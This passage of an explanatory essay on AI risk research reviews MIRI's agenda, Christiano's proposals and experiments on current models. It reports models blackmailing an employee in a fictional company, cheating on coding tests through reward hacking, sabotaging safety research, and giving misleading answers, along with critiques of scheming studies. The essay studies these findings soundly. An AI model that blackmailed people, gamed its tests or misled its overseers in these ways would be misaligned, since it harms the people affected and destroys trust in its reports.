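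Dewey's main doubt was whether the theory would apply to the systems people build. He had found no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, an extension of Solomonoff's predictor that also chooses actions, was the closest thing to MIRI's goal. Two accomplished researchers told him that it had inspired them, but he saw that as a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was promising.

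Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the work. He doubted that they were put off by MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and some had found one of them novel and impressive, so they probably had not dismissed the work without reading it. Researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to make systems accept correction. But Dewey admitted that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was good philosophy, so computer scientists could also be overlooking good work.

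The figure dropped from 20% to 10% because an alternative seemed better to him, in which a system learns to reason from human examples and feedback. If MIRI's approach was missing something important, he expected at least some of the resulting failures to show up early, in weaker systems, where researchers could learn from them. He accepted that this would not work for a system that behaves well until it is powerful.

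Nate Soares replied in the comments that he didn't expect software to be free of bugs, and that the most likely result of a serious flaw was an AI system that didn't work at all. He worried about early design choices that look minor but are hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers have been dealing with the resulting security holes ever since.

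Soares also disputed that MIRI had no particular failures in mind. When Dewey asked for examples, he gave three kinds:

- a system might find extreme solutions that nobody intended
- its goal might match the intended one while it is weak and come apart from it later
- it might have reason to mislead its programmers

But he agreed that there was usually no simple link between any one of these failures and any one of MIRI's research problems. He expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help with all of them. Naming the failures answers part of the missing-pathway charge, since people can look for each one in real systems. The missing-agenda charge remains, because nobody could say how much a theorem about logical uncertainty would reduce the chance that a system misleads its programmers.

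Dewey still thought someone should fund the work, because few other funders would and a 10% chance of helping with such a large problem was worth something. He also thought 1% would be too low an estimate of the chance that MIRI's researchers were closer to the truth than he was. He recommended keeping MIRI at about its existing size. Open Philanthropy (2017) then renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2,652,500 over two years. Including the first grant, the total was about $6.9 million. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund the agenda even though it was not convinced that this was the best approach.

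### Four defences of the theory

People defended this research with different arguments. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) collected four defences from papers, forum posts and conversations, along with the answers to each.

| Defence | What the research would provide | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful understanding, with no claim that it matters more than other research | It might also help people build more capable AI, which would leave less time for safety |
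| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about goals and reasoning, without which alignment is hopeless | Other research reduces confusion too, and loose ideas may not be much help with real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from scratch | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI system will do | The same as for precise specification |

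Precise specification would help only if people built their systems using the theory, and companies might build something else first. Prediction would avoid that problem but is much more ambitious, because the theory would have to cover systems whose inner workings nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had defended the research as a route to prediction, although critics, possibly including Dewey, sometimes wrote as if MIRI had.

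MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion. They compared designing a safe superintelligence without it to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. An agenda with this goal is hard to evaluate because people usually recognise their confusion only after it has cleared. A funder can check whether Garrabrant's theorem is correct, but checking whether anyone is now less confused about AI in a way that matters is much harder.

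### Problems in existing machine learning

In June 2016, a few months before MIRI announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy, Amodei, Paul Christiano and four other researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei had worried in 2011 that ideas about friendly AI might never apply to real systems. The paper used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems related to accidents in machine learning systems.

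1. Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
2. Reward hacking: the robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
3. Scalable oversight: the owner can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from a few answers that it should throw away sweet wrappers but not phones.
4. Safe exploration: the robot should try out different ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
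5. Distributional shift: a robot that learned to clean offices may do something dangerous in a factory.

Researchers could start work on any of the problems on the list at once, using existing systems and ordinary experiments. They also didn't need to believe in superintelligence, which made it easier for universities and companies to take up the problems. For the same reason, the list did little to support the long-term argument. Someone could agree that a cleaning robot might break a vase and still think the idea of AI causing human extinction was absurd. A solution might help with much stronger systems, but researchers would have to show that separately.

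Christiano connected this kind of work to the long-term risk by arguing, also in 2016, that people might build extremely capable AI with methods much like the existing ones, without any new theory of intelligence. He concluded that researchers should find out how to align systems built with those methods. The work would be essential if nobody invented better methods, and it might still be useful if someone did.

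His main proposal was to build a trustworthy system in stages. Suppose a person cannot check a long engineering plan but can check a single page. The person splits the plan into small questions, gives each to an AI assistant, and puts the answers together. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses several copies of it for a harder task. If every stage preserves what the person intended, the final assistant could be far more capable than the person and still be safe. But errors might build up. If each stage has a 99% chance of preserving the person's intentions, the chance that all ten stages do so is about 90%.

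Christiano thought the assistant would not need a perfect understanding of human values. In a passage Dewey quotes, Christiano argues that even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. An assistant that starts out roughly right would ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and could improve from there. This was Dewey's main reason for rating MIRI's approach lower. The argument is weaker for a system that understands what people want but is not motivated to provide it.

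One commenter on Dewey's essay suspected that Christiano's proposal looked better only because fewer people had tried to find problems with it. Christiano thought the proposal was easier to criticise, because he was already writing code. He also expected MIRI to run into many of the same difficulties. A logical inductor, for example, could be unreliable in much the same ways as a trained neural network.

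Safety research that used existing methods could also make AI systems more capable, a disadvantage that MIRI's theorems mostly avoided. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed how to train a system using people's judgments about which of two behaviours was better, and companies later used this method to turn language models into helpful chatbots. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *What just happened?* (August 2026) that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities, and that "alignment research" and "capabilities research" have become hard to tell apart. If he is right, the researchers met the demand for concrete work partly by helping to build the systems they were worried about. This is why Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to measure how their methods affect general capability.

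### MIRI and Karnofsky change course

MIRI began several new lines of technical research in 2017 and kept most of the results private. At the end of 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed, and by 2024 it had made policy and communications its priority. Critics can fairly take this as support for their doubts about the original agenda. But Dewey was sceptical because he thought other alignment research was more promising, while MIRI's leaders have become more worried about the danger from AI and think no alignment research is likely to succeed in time.

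Karnofsky came to take the danger of AI more seriously. He had once assumed that AI experts had good reasons not to worry, even if they didn't explain them, and he had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one. In a passage published by Open Philanthropy, he says he changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers, saw how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard about a safety conference in Puerto Rico. Karnofsky (2016) adds that many of MIRI's early supporters had told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation, and that for a while he took this to be his main disagreement with them. None of this improved his view of MIRI's technical agenda, about which his organisation expressed "strong reservations" the same year.

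Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview that July with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he listed 39 projects he wanted to see and said that AI safety no longer mainly needed theorists who could invent their own research problems. He said people could now do well-defined work with clear results: "If you’re trying to solve a problem, you’ll know if you solved it." This is close to what he had asked Tallinn for in 2011. He acknowledged that he is not a neutral judge. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and he thinks people should consider working there partly because there is so much useful safety work to do.

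He also said this kind of work might miss an AI system that wanted to take over but behaved well until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Researchers might find some signs of deception inside the system, he said, but they would be unlikely to have convincing evidence if it never behaved badly.

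## What have experiments on current models shown?

Biologists often study a human disease by breeding mice that develop it. Similarly, AI researchers can study a suspected flaw by deliberately giving it to a model, or by training the model in conditions where they expect the flaw to appear. They call the result a model organism. Since 2025, experiments of this kind have let people test parts of the risk argument that Karnofsky and MIRI could only debate.

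### What can a model organism establish?

Researchers can use a model organism to test a method on a case where the right answer is already known. If auditors find no hidden goal in an ordinary model, they may have missed one, or there may be none to find. In 2025, Anthropic researchers therefore trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train chatbots, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others could test their own auditing methods.

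A model organism can also be an existence proof, showing that something is possible by producing a case of it. One well-documented exception is enough to refute the claim that training a model to write bad code can only make it worse at code, but it doesn't show how often such exceptions would occur elsewhere.

Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave their model a hidden goal, so the experiment can't show that ordinary training would produce one. Experiments are more informative about the risk when a model misbehaves in ways nobody trained it to.

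### Training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. When the researchers then asked about other subjects, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

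The team also trained comparison models, some on secure code and others on insecure code in an educational context. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither set of examples produced the effect. The secure-code result shows that fine-tuning on programming was not enough to cause the misbehaviour. Because the educational examples also contained insecure code, the misbehaviour seems to have depended on what the examples implied about why the assistant was writing insecure code.

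The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 preregistered questions, a difference that Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The 6% is the better estimate, though it describes only one list of questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein then ran the largest replication so far, using GPT-4o and twelve open models, whose files anyone can download. They trained one version of each open model on secure code and another on insecure code, and did everything twice with different random starting conditions. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences, and another AI model graded the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence was about being betrayed by a trusted person. The secure-code version of one model completed it by ending the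 friendship, while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun.

GPT-4o again became more misaligned, on all six tests that Schreiber and Goldstein used. But only two of the twelve open models showed a clear effect in both runs. The table lists the five open models that showed a clear effect in at least one run. The gap is how many points lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version.

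| Model | Parameters | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (could be chance) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (could be chance) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (could be chance) | 1.00 |

Larger models tended to show a bigger gap, with a correlation of 0.67, but this depends a lot on a few very large models, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. An earlier study of open models found rates well under 1%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The two results are compatible because the models in the earlier study had at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

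In most of the affected runs, the wider misbehaviour appeared only after the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. This is less reassuring for other kinds of training, because when they used reckless medical advice instead of code, all twelve models became more misaligned, and much earlier. Some of this misalignment may not count as emergent, however, because many of the test sentences were about harm and safety, which is close to what the medical examples taught.

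Domingues and colleagues removed this overlap by leaving out any test question on the same subject as the training examples. They trained eight open models on thirteen sets of harmful examples. For twelve of the sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same requests with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the fine-tuning nor the test questions alone can explain the effect. The team also checked whether the models had simply become less capable.

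The team scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Two models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single percentage is of little use for predicting what a model will do. The study's main weakness is that the team trained each model only once on each set. One copy might have picked up a habit by chance, as in the invented experiment with the flawed grader.

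Seemingly minor features of the training examples also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers made models misaligned and then seemed to cure them almost at once with a few good examples. Most of this rapid recovery came from differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related experiment without any training. The researchers put eight examples of harmful answers into a model's input, then asked it about something else. When they presented the examples as demonstrations for the model to continue, about 32% of its scored answers were misaligned if the examples gave bad financial advice, and 34% if they gave bad sports advice. When they presented the same content as documents, about 1% of scored answers were misaligned for both topics. This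 fits Betley's educational comparison, where harmful content also had little effect in a different context.

### Training that rewards cheating

Betley's team chose examples of bad behaviour and trained a model on them. A careful company could avoid doing that. Reward hacking is harder to avoid, because developers often don't know that their tests are flawed.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose tests could be cheated. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The models learned to cheat, and they also developed harmful behaviours that the training had not rewarded. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), they reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users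 and sabotaged safety research.

In one comparison, MacDiarmid's team told the models during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. These models also cheated, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour. So cheating alone was not enough to cause it, and the meaning of the cheating in context seems to have mattered, as with the insecure code.

Anthropic ran its experiment on its own models and training systems, which outsiders could not use. Jose and Stastny, working at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, built a public version with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so an honest solution would fail. For the control, they trained the model on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. They ran each condition five times.

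The replication succeeded. By the end, the models in the flawed version were cheating almost every time and had become more misaligned than the models trained with the loopholes closed. Models told that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny's misalignment score is an average of ten measures. Eight come from conversations in which another AI model probes for bad behaviour, and two come from invented workplaces. The five models that had learned to cheat without the instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't mean the models misbehaved in 25% to 36% of ordinary conversations.

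Other researchers have had less success producing the effect in open models. Some teams trained models that cheated reliably but became misaligned in other ways only in some runs, or hardly at all. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. Nobody has yet worked out which differences between the models or the training explain the different results. Researchers are also less likely to publish experiments that found no effect, so the published studies may make the effect look easier to produce than it is.

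In both Anthropic's experiment and Jose and Stastny's, the researchers gave the models information about the loopholes to help them learn to cheat. The results therefore show what can follow once a model cheats regularly, but they are weaker evidence of how often a model would start cheating without help.

### Models in fictional companies

In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on existing models, which the researchers had not trained to do anything bad. The researchers gave the models a job in a fictional company, with a goal and access to emails. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an employee who might block the goal was having an affair. Models sometimes used the affair to blackmail him.

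This experiment bears more directly on the AI systems people already use, because it tested models without first giving them a flaw. But Anthropic acknowledged in supplementary material that the carefully built scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The experiment shows that a model can produce blackmail without being told to. The blackmail rates apply to this scenario, and nobody knows how closely real offices resemble it.

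### Scheming and the ape-language studies

A month later, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticised much of the research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. The twelve researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

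The most famous of these apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. But when Terrace recorded every interaction and counted the signs, he found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", sixteen signs long, was a repetitive demand for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the whole field.

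Summerfield and his colleagues think AI researchers are at risk of similar mistakes. They have four complaints.

1. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. In 2023, people widely reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out machines. Fewer people mentioned that a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. The instructions to the model are not public, so nobody else can tell how much the researcher prompted the lie.
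2. Studies often lack a hypothesis and a suitable control. In research on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, one team told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. It did. This could show only that models follow instructions, which would worry governments much less.
3. The theory is weak. Researchers have told a model to complete a task at all costs and also to shut down, and have reported that it sometimes keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with a model that has an instruction to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. If it wavers between them, nobody sees a threat to humanity, but the conflict between instructions has the same form.
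4. Researchers exaggerate what their results mean. One team showed that models could often tell whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, and concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them. Summerfield's team replies that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

Summerfield and his colleagues recommend that researchers who present a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurs, and include a control that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. They say researchers should specify what would count as scheming, and vary the instructions and training to find out where the behaviour comes from. Before calling an answer deceptive, researchers should have evidence that the system held accurate information and gave a false answer anyway. They also suggest preregistration and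 adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together.

They accept that scheming is possible in theory, because developers can specify rewards badly and models learn from text full of people plotting. They want better methods because they think the danger should be taken seriously, and because poor studies could discredit good ones.

### Replies to the critique

Summerfield's team accepts that the comparison with apes is limited, because apes weren't getting better at language every few months as AI models are. They also accept that a study with every possible control might come out too late to be useful, but they think researchers have favoured speed too much. AI researchers can make identical copies of a model and train each one differently, so good controls are often much easier for them than they were for Terrace and others who worked with chimpanzees.

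Another reply is that researchers should accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome should not affect how anyone judges the evidence for it. They are right, but someone can recognise that the evidence is weak and still decide that it justifies precautions.

One person responding online objected to blaming researchers for how journalists retell their work, and doubted that anyone who wrote up the GPT-4 example had expected so much attention. This is a fair defence against complaints about newspaper stories, but it is less convincing for the papers themselves, since one of the most prominent is titled "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming".

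### Do the complaints apply to the three experiments?

The insecure-code experiment does well against these criticisms. Summerfield and colleagues themselves praise it for testing carefully when the behaviour spreads beyond its original setting, and cite its preregistration. Betley's team had suitable comparison groups, and later researchers have added better ones. The complaint about anecdotes applies mainly to how people talk about the experiment, because an answer about wiping out humanity is easier to remember than a 6% rate of misaligned answers.

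The complaint about theory is still partly right. Domingues and colleagues describe several competing explanations. The training might strengthen a villainous character that the model had already learned from its original data, the model might respond to the intentions that the examples imply, or the cause might lie in the training process itself. Supporters of each explanation have used different models and data, so nobody has properly tested them against each other. There is also some risk of exaggerating the results, because a model that gives a disturbing answer, such as praise for human extinction, has not tried to cause extinction.

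The study of cheating also has good controls, particularly in Jose and Stastny's version with the loopholes closed. Its theory is better than Betley's in one respect, because it tested a possible cause of the misalignment. If a model becomes misaligned because it has learned to do something it associates with bad behaviour, then removing that association by telling it that cheating is acceptable should prevent the harm, and it did in Jose and Stastny's experiment.

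Jose and Stastny also tried to remove the association by training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating, even when someone argued against it. Unexpectedly, once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than the five earlier scores. Chance would put the four highest of the nine scores in this group about 0.8% of the time (1 in 126).

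Researchers therefore don't yet understand the cause well enough to predict what a change in training will do. The result also supports Summerfield's warning about interpretation, because the model's statements about cheating poorly predicted how it would behave.

The complaints apply most strongly to the experiments set in fictional companies. The blackmail scenario left the models few alternatives, and it had no comparison that could show whether a model was pursuing a harmful goal or playing the part it seemed to have been given. It is a weak test in the earlier sense, since a harmless system that is good at continuing stories might blackmail the employee too. Summerfield and colleagues also object to Anthropic's conclusion that models are "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", which attributes intentions the experiment did not establish.

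The objection that a model was only playing a part may not matter much to a company that uses AI agents. If an agent with access to real email sends a blackmail message, the employee still receives it. The objection matters more for the long-term argument, which requires systems that keep pursuing a goal when the scenario changes.

Jose and Stastny show how researchers can use the same kind of scenario more effectively. Two of their ten measures are invented workplaces, one of which is a variation on Anthropic's blackmail scenario. They put models with different training into each workplace a hundred times. Because all the models faced the same pressure, the pressure alone can't explain a difference between them. Researchers can't use the scenario to tell how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real company, but it can help them tell whether a particular kind of training makes models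 behave worse.

### When is a misleading answer deceptive?

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) addresses the complaint about theory. Suppose one coin toss determines whether a program trades on inside information, and another determines whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time, it will trade and not admit it. The result looks deceptive, but the program did not produce the false report because of its effect on anyone.

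A guessing game shows a similar problem. A researcher asks a model to choose a secret number and say only that it is ready, then later asks for the number. If the researcher repeats the game identically up to the last answer and allows randomness only in that answer, the model may give 7 in one game and 3 in another. The model was in the same state in both games before it answered, so it cannot have chosen different numbers beforehand, and it would be a mistake to treat the final answer as a report of an earlier choice.

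The insider-trading case also suggests a test, which is to compare how often a model that made the trade falsely denies it with how often a model that did not make the trade falsely admits to one. Only the false denial benefits the model, by letting it keep its profit. If both false answers are equally common, the model is probably just unreliable. If false denials are more common, that is some evidence that the advantage of misleading somebody affects what the model says.

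Shkolnikov ran experiments of this kind on two families of open models and got mixed results. Some answers looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism that would have made them so. In other cases, changing what the listener knew changed how strongly the model favoured a false answer, which is better evidence of deception than a suspicious transcript. The work comes from a single independent researcher, however, so it would be worth repeating on more capable models.

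Shkolnikov also argues that even a real deceptive mechanism would not show that the model formed the goal itself, because the instructions or training data might have supplied it. This is a fair point about agency but matters less for safety, because a goal from training data could do as much damage as any other if it persisted across situations. None of the three main experiments measured how long a goal lasts in ordinary use.

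### How common is this outside experiments?

The experiments show that some of the feared mechanisms occur. Training on a narrow task or cheating in training can cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas, and existing models can choose harmful actions when a scenario pushes them to do so. To estimate how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use, researchers would also need to know how often the conditions that cause it arise.

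The rate of harmful responses in ordinary use is the probability that a situation like those at the fictional companies arises, multiplied by the probability that the model then does something harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a situation arises in one conversation in ten million and the model responds harmfully 20% of the time. That is one harmful response in fifty million conversations, or about twenty a day if there are a billion conversations a day. The experiment provides evidence only about the second probability, which could be very different in a less contrived situation.

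The training experiments leave a similar gap. Developers already know that reward hacking happens in real training, but they would also need to know how much of it they miss and how often that leads to anything worse. Records from the companies' own training might answer this, but repeating the laboratory experiments wouldn't.

These results are even further from showing that AI would cause a catastrophe. They are most relevant to the third claim in Carlsmith's argument, that it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that merely look attractive to use. Emergent misalignment is some evidence for this, since it shows that developers can cause broad misbehaviour without meaning to. But a model that recommends violence to its users would not look attractive for long, and Schreiber and Goldstein could usually avoid the misalignment caused by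 training on insecure code by ending the training earlier. The experiments provide almost no evidence about Carlsmith's fifth claim, that people would fail to contain a power-seeking system after it had begun to do enormous damage.

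## Have the risk arguments made predictions that could have failed?

Most of these experiments came years after the arguments they are supposed to support. Critics can therefore say that proponents cite results as support only after seeing them, which would count for little by Lakatos's standard. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what proponents predicted beforehand and whether those predictions could have turned out wrong.

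### The charge from Mechanize

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, make the most detailed version of the charge that the risk arguments lack a test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the three consider the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for AI risk. They have a commercial interest in the answer, since Mechanize builds environments for training AI models and critics tell them that this work will destroy the world.

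Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training with anything like current methods will give AI systems preferences very different from human ones, and that once the systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Because the claim about training covers current methods, Barnett and colleagues expected evidence from existing models. In Yudkowsky and Soares's main chapter on the subject, they found a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an invented AI company, but almost no research.

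It is fair for critics to ask that a theory of long-term AI risk also predict something testable about earlier, weaker systems. They don't ask anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof, which they say would be unreasonable.

The book's online appendix lists some evidence. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, several models chose to kill a person in an invented scenario, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is recognisably human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They think a theory of "human drives"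 fits better.

This is a good objection to the list, but the rival theory is hardly easier to refute. People have done almost everything that a chatbot could do in text, so nearly any behaviour would fit the theory. The best evidence of something inhuman is the strange way models respond to inputs designed to confuse them. Barnett and colleagues set this evidence aside because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such inputs. They may be right, but they are also protecting their theory from evidence that seems to count against it.

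A reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the preferences need not be alien for disaster to follow, since one person with overwhelming power could be a disaster for everybody else. This supports the wider risk argument more than the book's argument, in which alien preferences are central.

Barnett and colleagues have a stronger argument when they discuss good behaviour. Millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about what the system wants, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

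Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat a shocking public failure as strong evidence for alien drives and a friendly model as weak evidence against them, but weak evidence adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10% chance of such a failure if it has alien drives, and a 1% chance if friendliness is easy to train. One failure then favours alien drives by ten to one. One model without a failure barely matters, because that outcome has a 90% chance under the first theory and a 99% chance under the second. But twenty such models in a row would favour easy friendliness by nearly seven to one, if their results were independent. Unless proponents of the alien-drives theory say roughly how many friendly models should change their minds, nobody can tell what would count against it.

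### Ngo asks Yudkowsky for a prediction

Richard Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for something similar in 2021, in long written conversations. Much of Yudkowsky's case depends on expected utility theory. The theory describes a decision-maker who multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. For someone who values every dollar equally, a 30% chance of $100 is better than a certain $20. Yudkowsky expects any AI system that can solve many new problems to work roughly like this.

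Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what the theory had ever predicted. Yudkowsky's first example was the Apollo programme, in which people shaped by evolution to run around the savanna went to the Moon. He added that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, the theory predicts that they will look for another. When Ngo kept asking for successful predictions, Yudkowsky said there were few new ones, because common sense already covered the obvious cases. He compared this with evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex, which he said impresses nobody, although the world could have contained creatures that wanted to roll down hills instead.

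Ngo replied that people have also drawn plenty of new predictions from evolution. He expected a deep theory to be useful in unexpected places. Probability theory, for example, led to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. He warned that people easily overrate a theory that fits the data they already have, and that advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this.

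Yudkowsky answered that anyone studying general intelligence has only two major examples, natural selection and humans, and has already seen what both produced. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has to guess which way is north, and who should walk less confidently than someone with a map. That is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but in making the comparison he conceded that his theory deserves less confidence than one with a record of successful predictions. His conclusions were still very confident. Earlier in the conversation, he had put the chance that some unexpected development would save humanity below 10%, partly because he thought people were too unprepared to use one.

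He also made a prediction that could clearly fail. He expected AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, "to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized". Companies now sell driverless rides in several American cities, so the prediction was wrong if taken literally, though he may have meant much more widespread use.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for an experiment whose result they would predict differently. Ngo asked what Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, about the abilities AI would gain before AGI. Yudkowsky could think of nothing in particular, and said that on his view he wasn't supposed to know. Ngo then suggested giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with those of GPT-3, an early large language model. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison was unequal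 because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He also would not have changed his mind if a later model could hold its own against an economics professor by reusing arguments from the internet, since he thought this had nothing to do with being able to do science. Ngo said this wasn't unreasonable but made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

Yudkowsky doubted that training could make an AI system better at science than a "village idiot" unless the system already had a good deal of general intelligence. Language models are now far better than that at many scientific tasks, but this proves him wrong only if they lack general intelligence. The two men had not agreed on a test for general intelligence, so each could say the result supported him.

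Yudkowsky admitted that in his debates with the economist Robin Hanson around 2008, he concentrated on systems that improve themselves and missed the possibility that developers would get powerful systems just by training on thousands of chips. He still thinks the argument about self-improvement is correct for more advanced systems. Ngo answered that the argument depended on an unstated assumption that nothing else would make it less relevant, and that this assumption had now failed once. In Lakatos's terms, Yudkowsky kept the hard core of his theory and changed the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions after the fact, which doesn't count as a successful prediction.

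### How good are the replies?

A claim can be true even if nobody can check it yet. Another reader of the Mechanize essay argued that current models may be unable to deceive their trainers in sophisticated ways, so experiments on them would not reveal the problem. But someone who can describe how a more capable model would do it still has a reason to be concerned. This argument justifies concern, but not the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

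Proponents also point out that optimists and pessimists often expect the same things from weak systems. If both expect chatbots to behave well for the next five years, then five years of good behaviour cannot favour either side, and the optimists' view is just as untestable as the pessimists'. This is a good reply when the predictions are identical, but often one side's are vaguer. Suppose an optimist sees a 90% chance that next year's models will follow instructions better than this year's, while a pessimist, who thinks that anything might happen before the catastrophe, puts the chance at 50%. Each year in which the models improve then favours the optimist by a factor of 1.8, and four such years by more than ten to one. A theory therefore becomes less credible relative to its rival if its supporters make only vague predictions about the near future while the rival's supporters make specific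 ones that turn out to be right.

Mechanize's founders predict a period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and in which people notice problems and correct them. If developers kept finding serious problems that they could not correct, that would be strong evidence against this view well before any catastrophe.

The most impressive reply is that proponents expected general, goal-directed AI when many experts did not. Tallinn's 2011 warning about tools becoming agents came true, and it deserves credit because informed people such as Karnofsky and Grace had thought AI might develop differently. But this prediction is about what AI can do and what people will buy, so Mechanize's founders, who build environments for training such systems, can accept it completely and still reject the conclusion about extinction.

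### Capability and misalignment predictions

A capability prediction is about what AI systems will be able to do, and a misalignment prediction is about whether they will do what their developers intended. People can have a good record on one and a poor record on the other. The table includes two capability predictions and one misalignment prediction from AI 2027, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

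| Type | Prediction | Source | Rival view | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Machines will become good at designing machines | Good, 1965 | People will keep doing the design | Partly right: AI speeds up AI companies' programming, but people still direct the work |
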